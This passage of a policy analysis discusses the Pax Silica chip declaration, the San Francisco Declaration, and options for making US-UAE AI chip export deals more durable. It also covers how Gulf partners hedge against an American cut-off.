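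Pax Silica's founding declaration creates few obligations. In the copy the Lithuanian government published, its sentences tend to begin "We believe" or "We support". The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the partners share the declaration and each has separate agreements with Washington. The UAE's chips still depend on its own agreement with Washington.

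Ten members, including the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, went a little further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but did not settle how to carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*). The State Department had announced a $250 million Pax Silica fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish that Congress had provided any of the money.

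Membership does not protect a country's chip supply. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration, and four days later BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore.

In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration, related to the initiative, that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). To join a safety treaty, many members of this group would have to reverse a position they had just taken. China would be hard to bring in, too. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

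Pax Silica could still help with audits. If its working group on technology security agreed a common standard, and Japanese, British and American inspectors all approved G42's data centres, a new Commerce Secretary would have to contradict two allies to call the sites unsafe.

### Ways to make a deal firmer

Governments could make the chip deals firmer without waiting for a treaty, and a treaty could later adopt the same terms. The options differ in what they need from Congress and in how much freedom Washington would lose:

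| Change | What it needs from Congress | What Washington gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term of several years in BIS's rules | Nothing | Very little, since BIS could still change the rule |
| Listed grounds for revocation in BIS's rules | Nothing | Little, for the same reason |
| Listed grounds or guaranteed licences in a statute | A law | The power to cut off a compliant buyer |
| Arbitration | Nothing, if the president has authority for the agreement and it excludes compensation | The final say on whether the partner broke the rules |
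| Several suppliers or a shared reserve | Probably money | The power to cut the partner off alone |

A fixed term would mainly change what happens if nobody acts. Pauly notes that it is harder to promise relief from sanctions than from military force, because a government must act to lift sanctions but only has to refrain from using force. Like sanctions relief, G42's exemption requires action, since it lapses unless BIS extends it. If BIS extended it to 2031, a new Commerce Secretary would have to remove G42 publicly instead of letting the exemption lapse.

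Listing the grounds for revocation in a regulation would add a little more protection. American agencies generally have to follow their own rules until they change them, so the Secretary would have to delete the list publicly before revoking a deal on other grounds. Only a statute with a narrow national security exception would stop her.

An arbitrator could not make BIS issue a licence, but could rule that Washington had stopped supply without good reason. The agreement could then let the UAE end its investments or buy Chinese equipment without breaking its promises. This remedy would not require an American court or any payment. But American governments have long refused to let outsiders judge their national security decisions, including at the World Trade Organization.

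A partner with several suppliers does not have to trust any one of them completely. Finding several independent suppliers of AI chips is difficult because Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras are all American, and American export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Nuclear fuel offers a possible model. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that comply with their safeguards but lose their normal supply. The United States contributed about $49 million to the reserve and the UAE contributed $10 million.

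Stored uranium stays usable, but chips become outdated within a few years, so a chip reserve would work better as a right to rent computing power in other countries, such as Japan and Britain. Washington would have to let those countries serve a customer it had just cut off, which any president would find hard to accept.

### How partner states hedge

A partner state that doubts American promises can also look for other suppliers. In 2024 Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley warned in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* that an overprotective United States might drive Gulf countries to its adversaries. Chinese chips have been a poor alternative so far, and Huawei found few Emirati buyers for them in 2025.

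Chinese models are easier to obtain. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a model from China's Alibaba and run on Cerebras hardware. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centres. If Washington restricted access to American models again, as it did in June 2026, these organisations could still run such models on the chips they already had.

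The UAE also has ways to hedge that don't involve China. If G42 lost its exemption, Emirati customers could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi from Microsoft, whose exemption has no end date. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and in American data centres would keep their value even if no more chips reached the Gulf. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects G42 from problems at either company, but not from BIS export controls.

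The UAE could hedge against a cut-off of American chips by keeping Huawei as a reserve supplier, but that would give a new Commerce Secretary a reason to impose one. A treaty could reduce this problem by stating which hedges were acceptable. For instance, it might allow Chinese models to run on audited American chips but ban Chinese hardware from the same data centres.

China's chipmakers will also affect how long American chips remain valuable enough to persuade other countries to join a treaty. O'Keefe warned that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement. In early 2026, Chinese factories were on course to make too few advanced chips that year to meet even Chinese demand. If they have chips to spare in the 2030s, the UAE will have less to fear from an American cut-off, and Washington will have less to offer in return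 for limits on AI.
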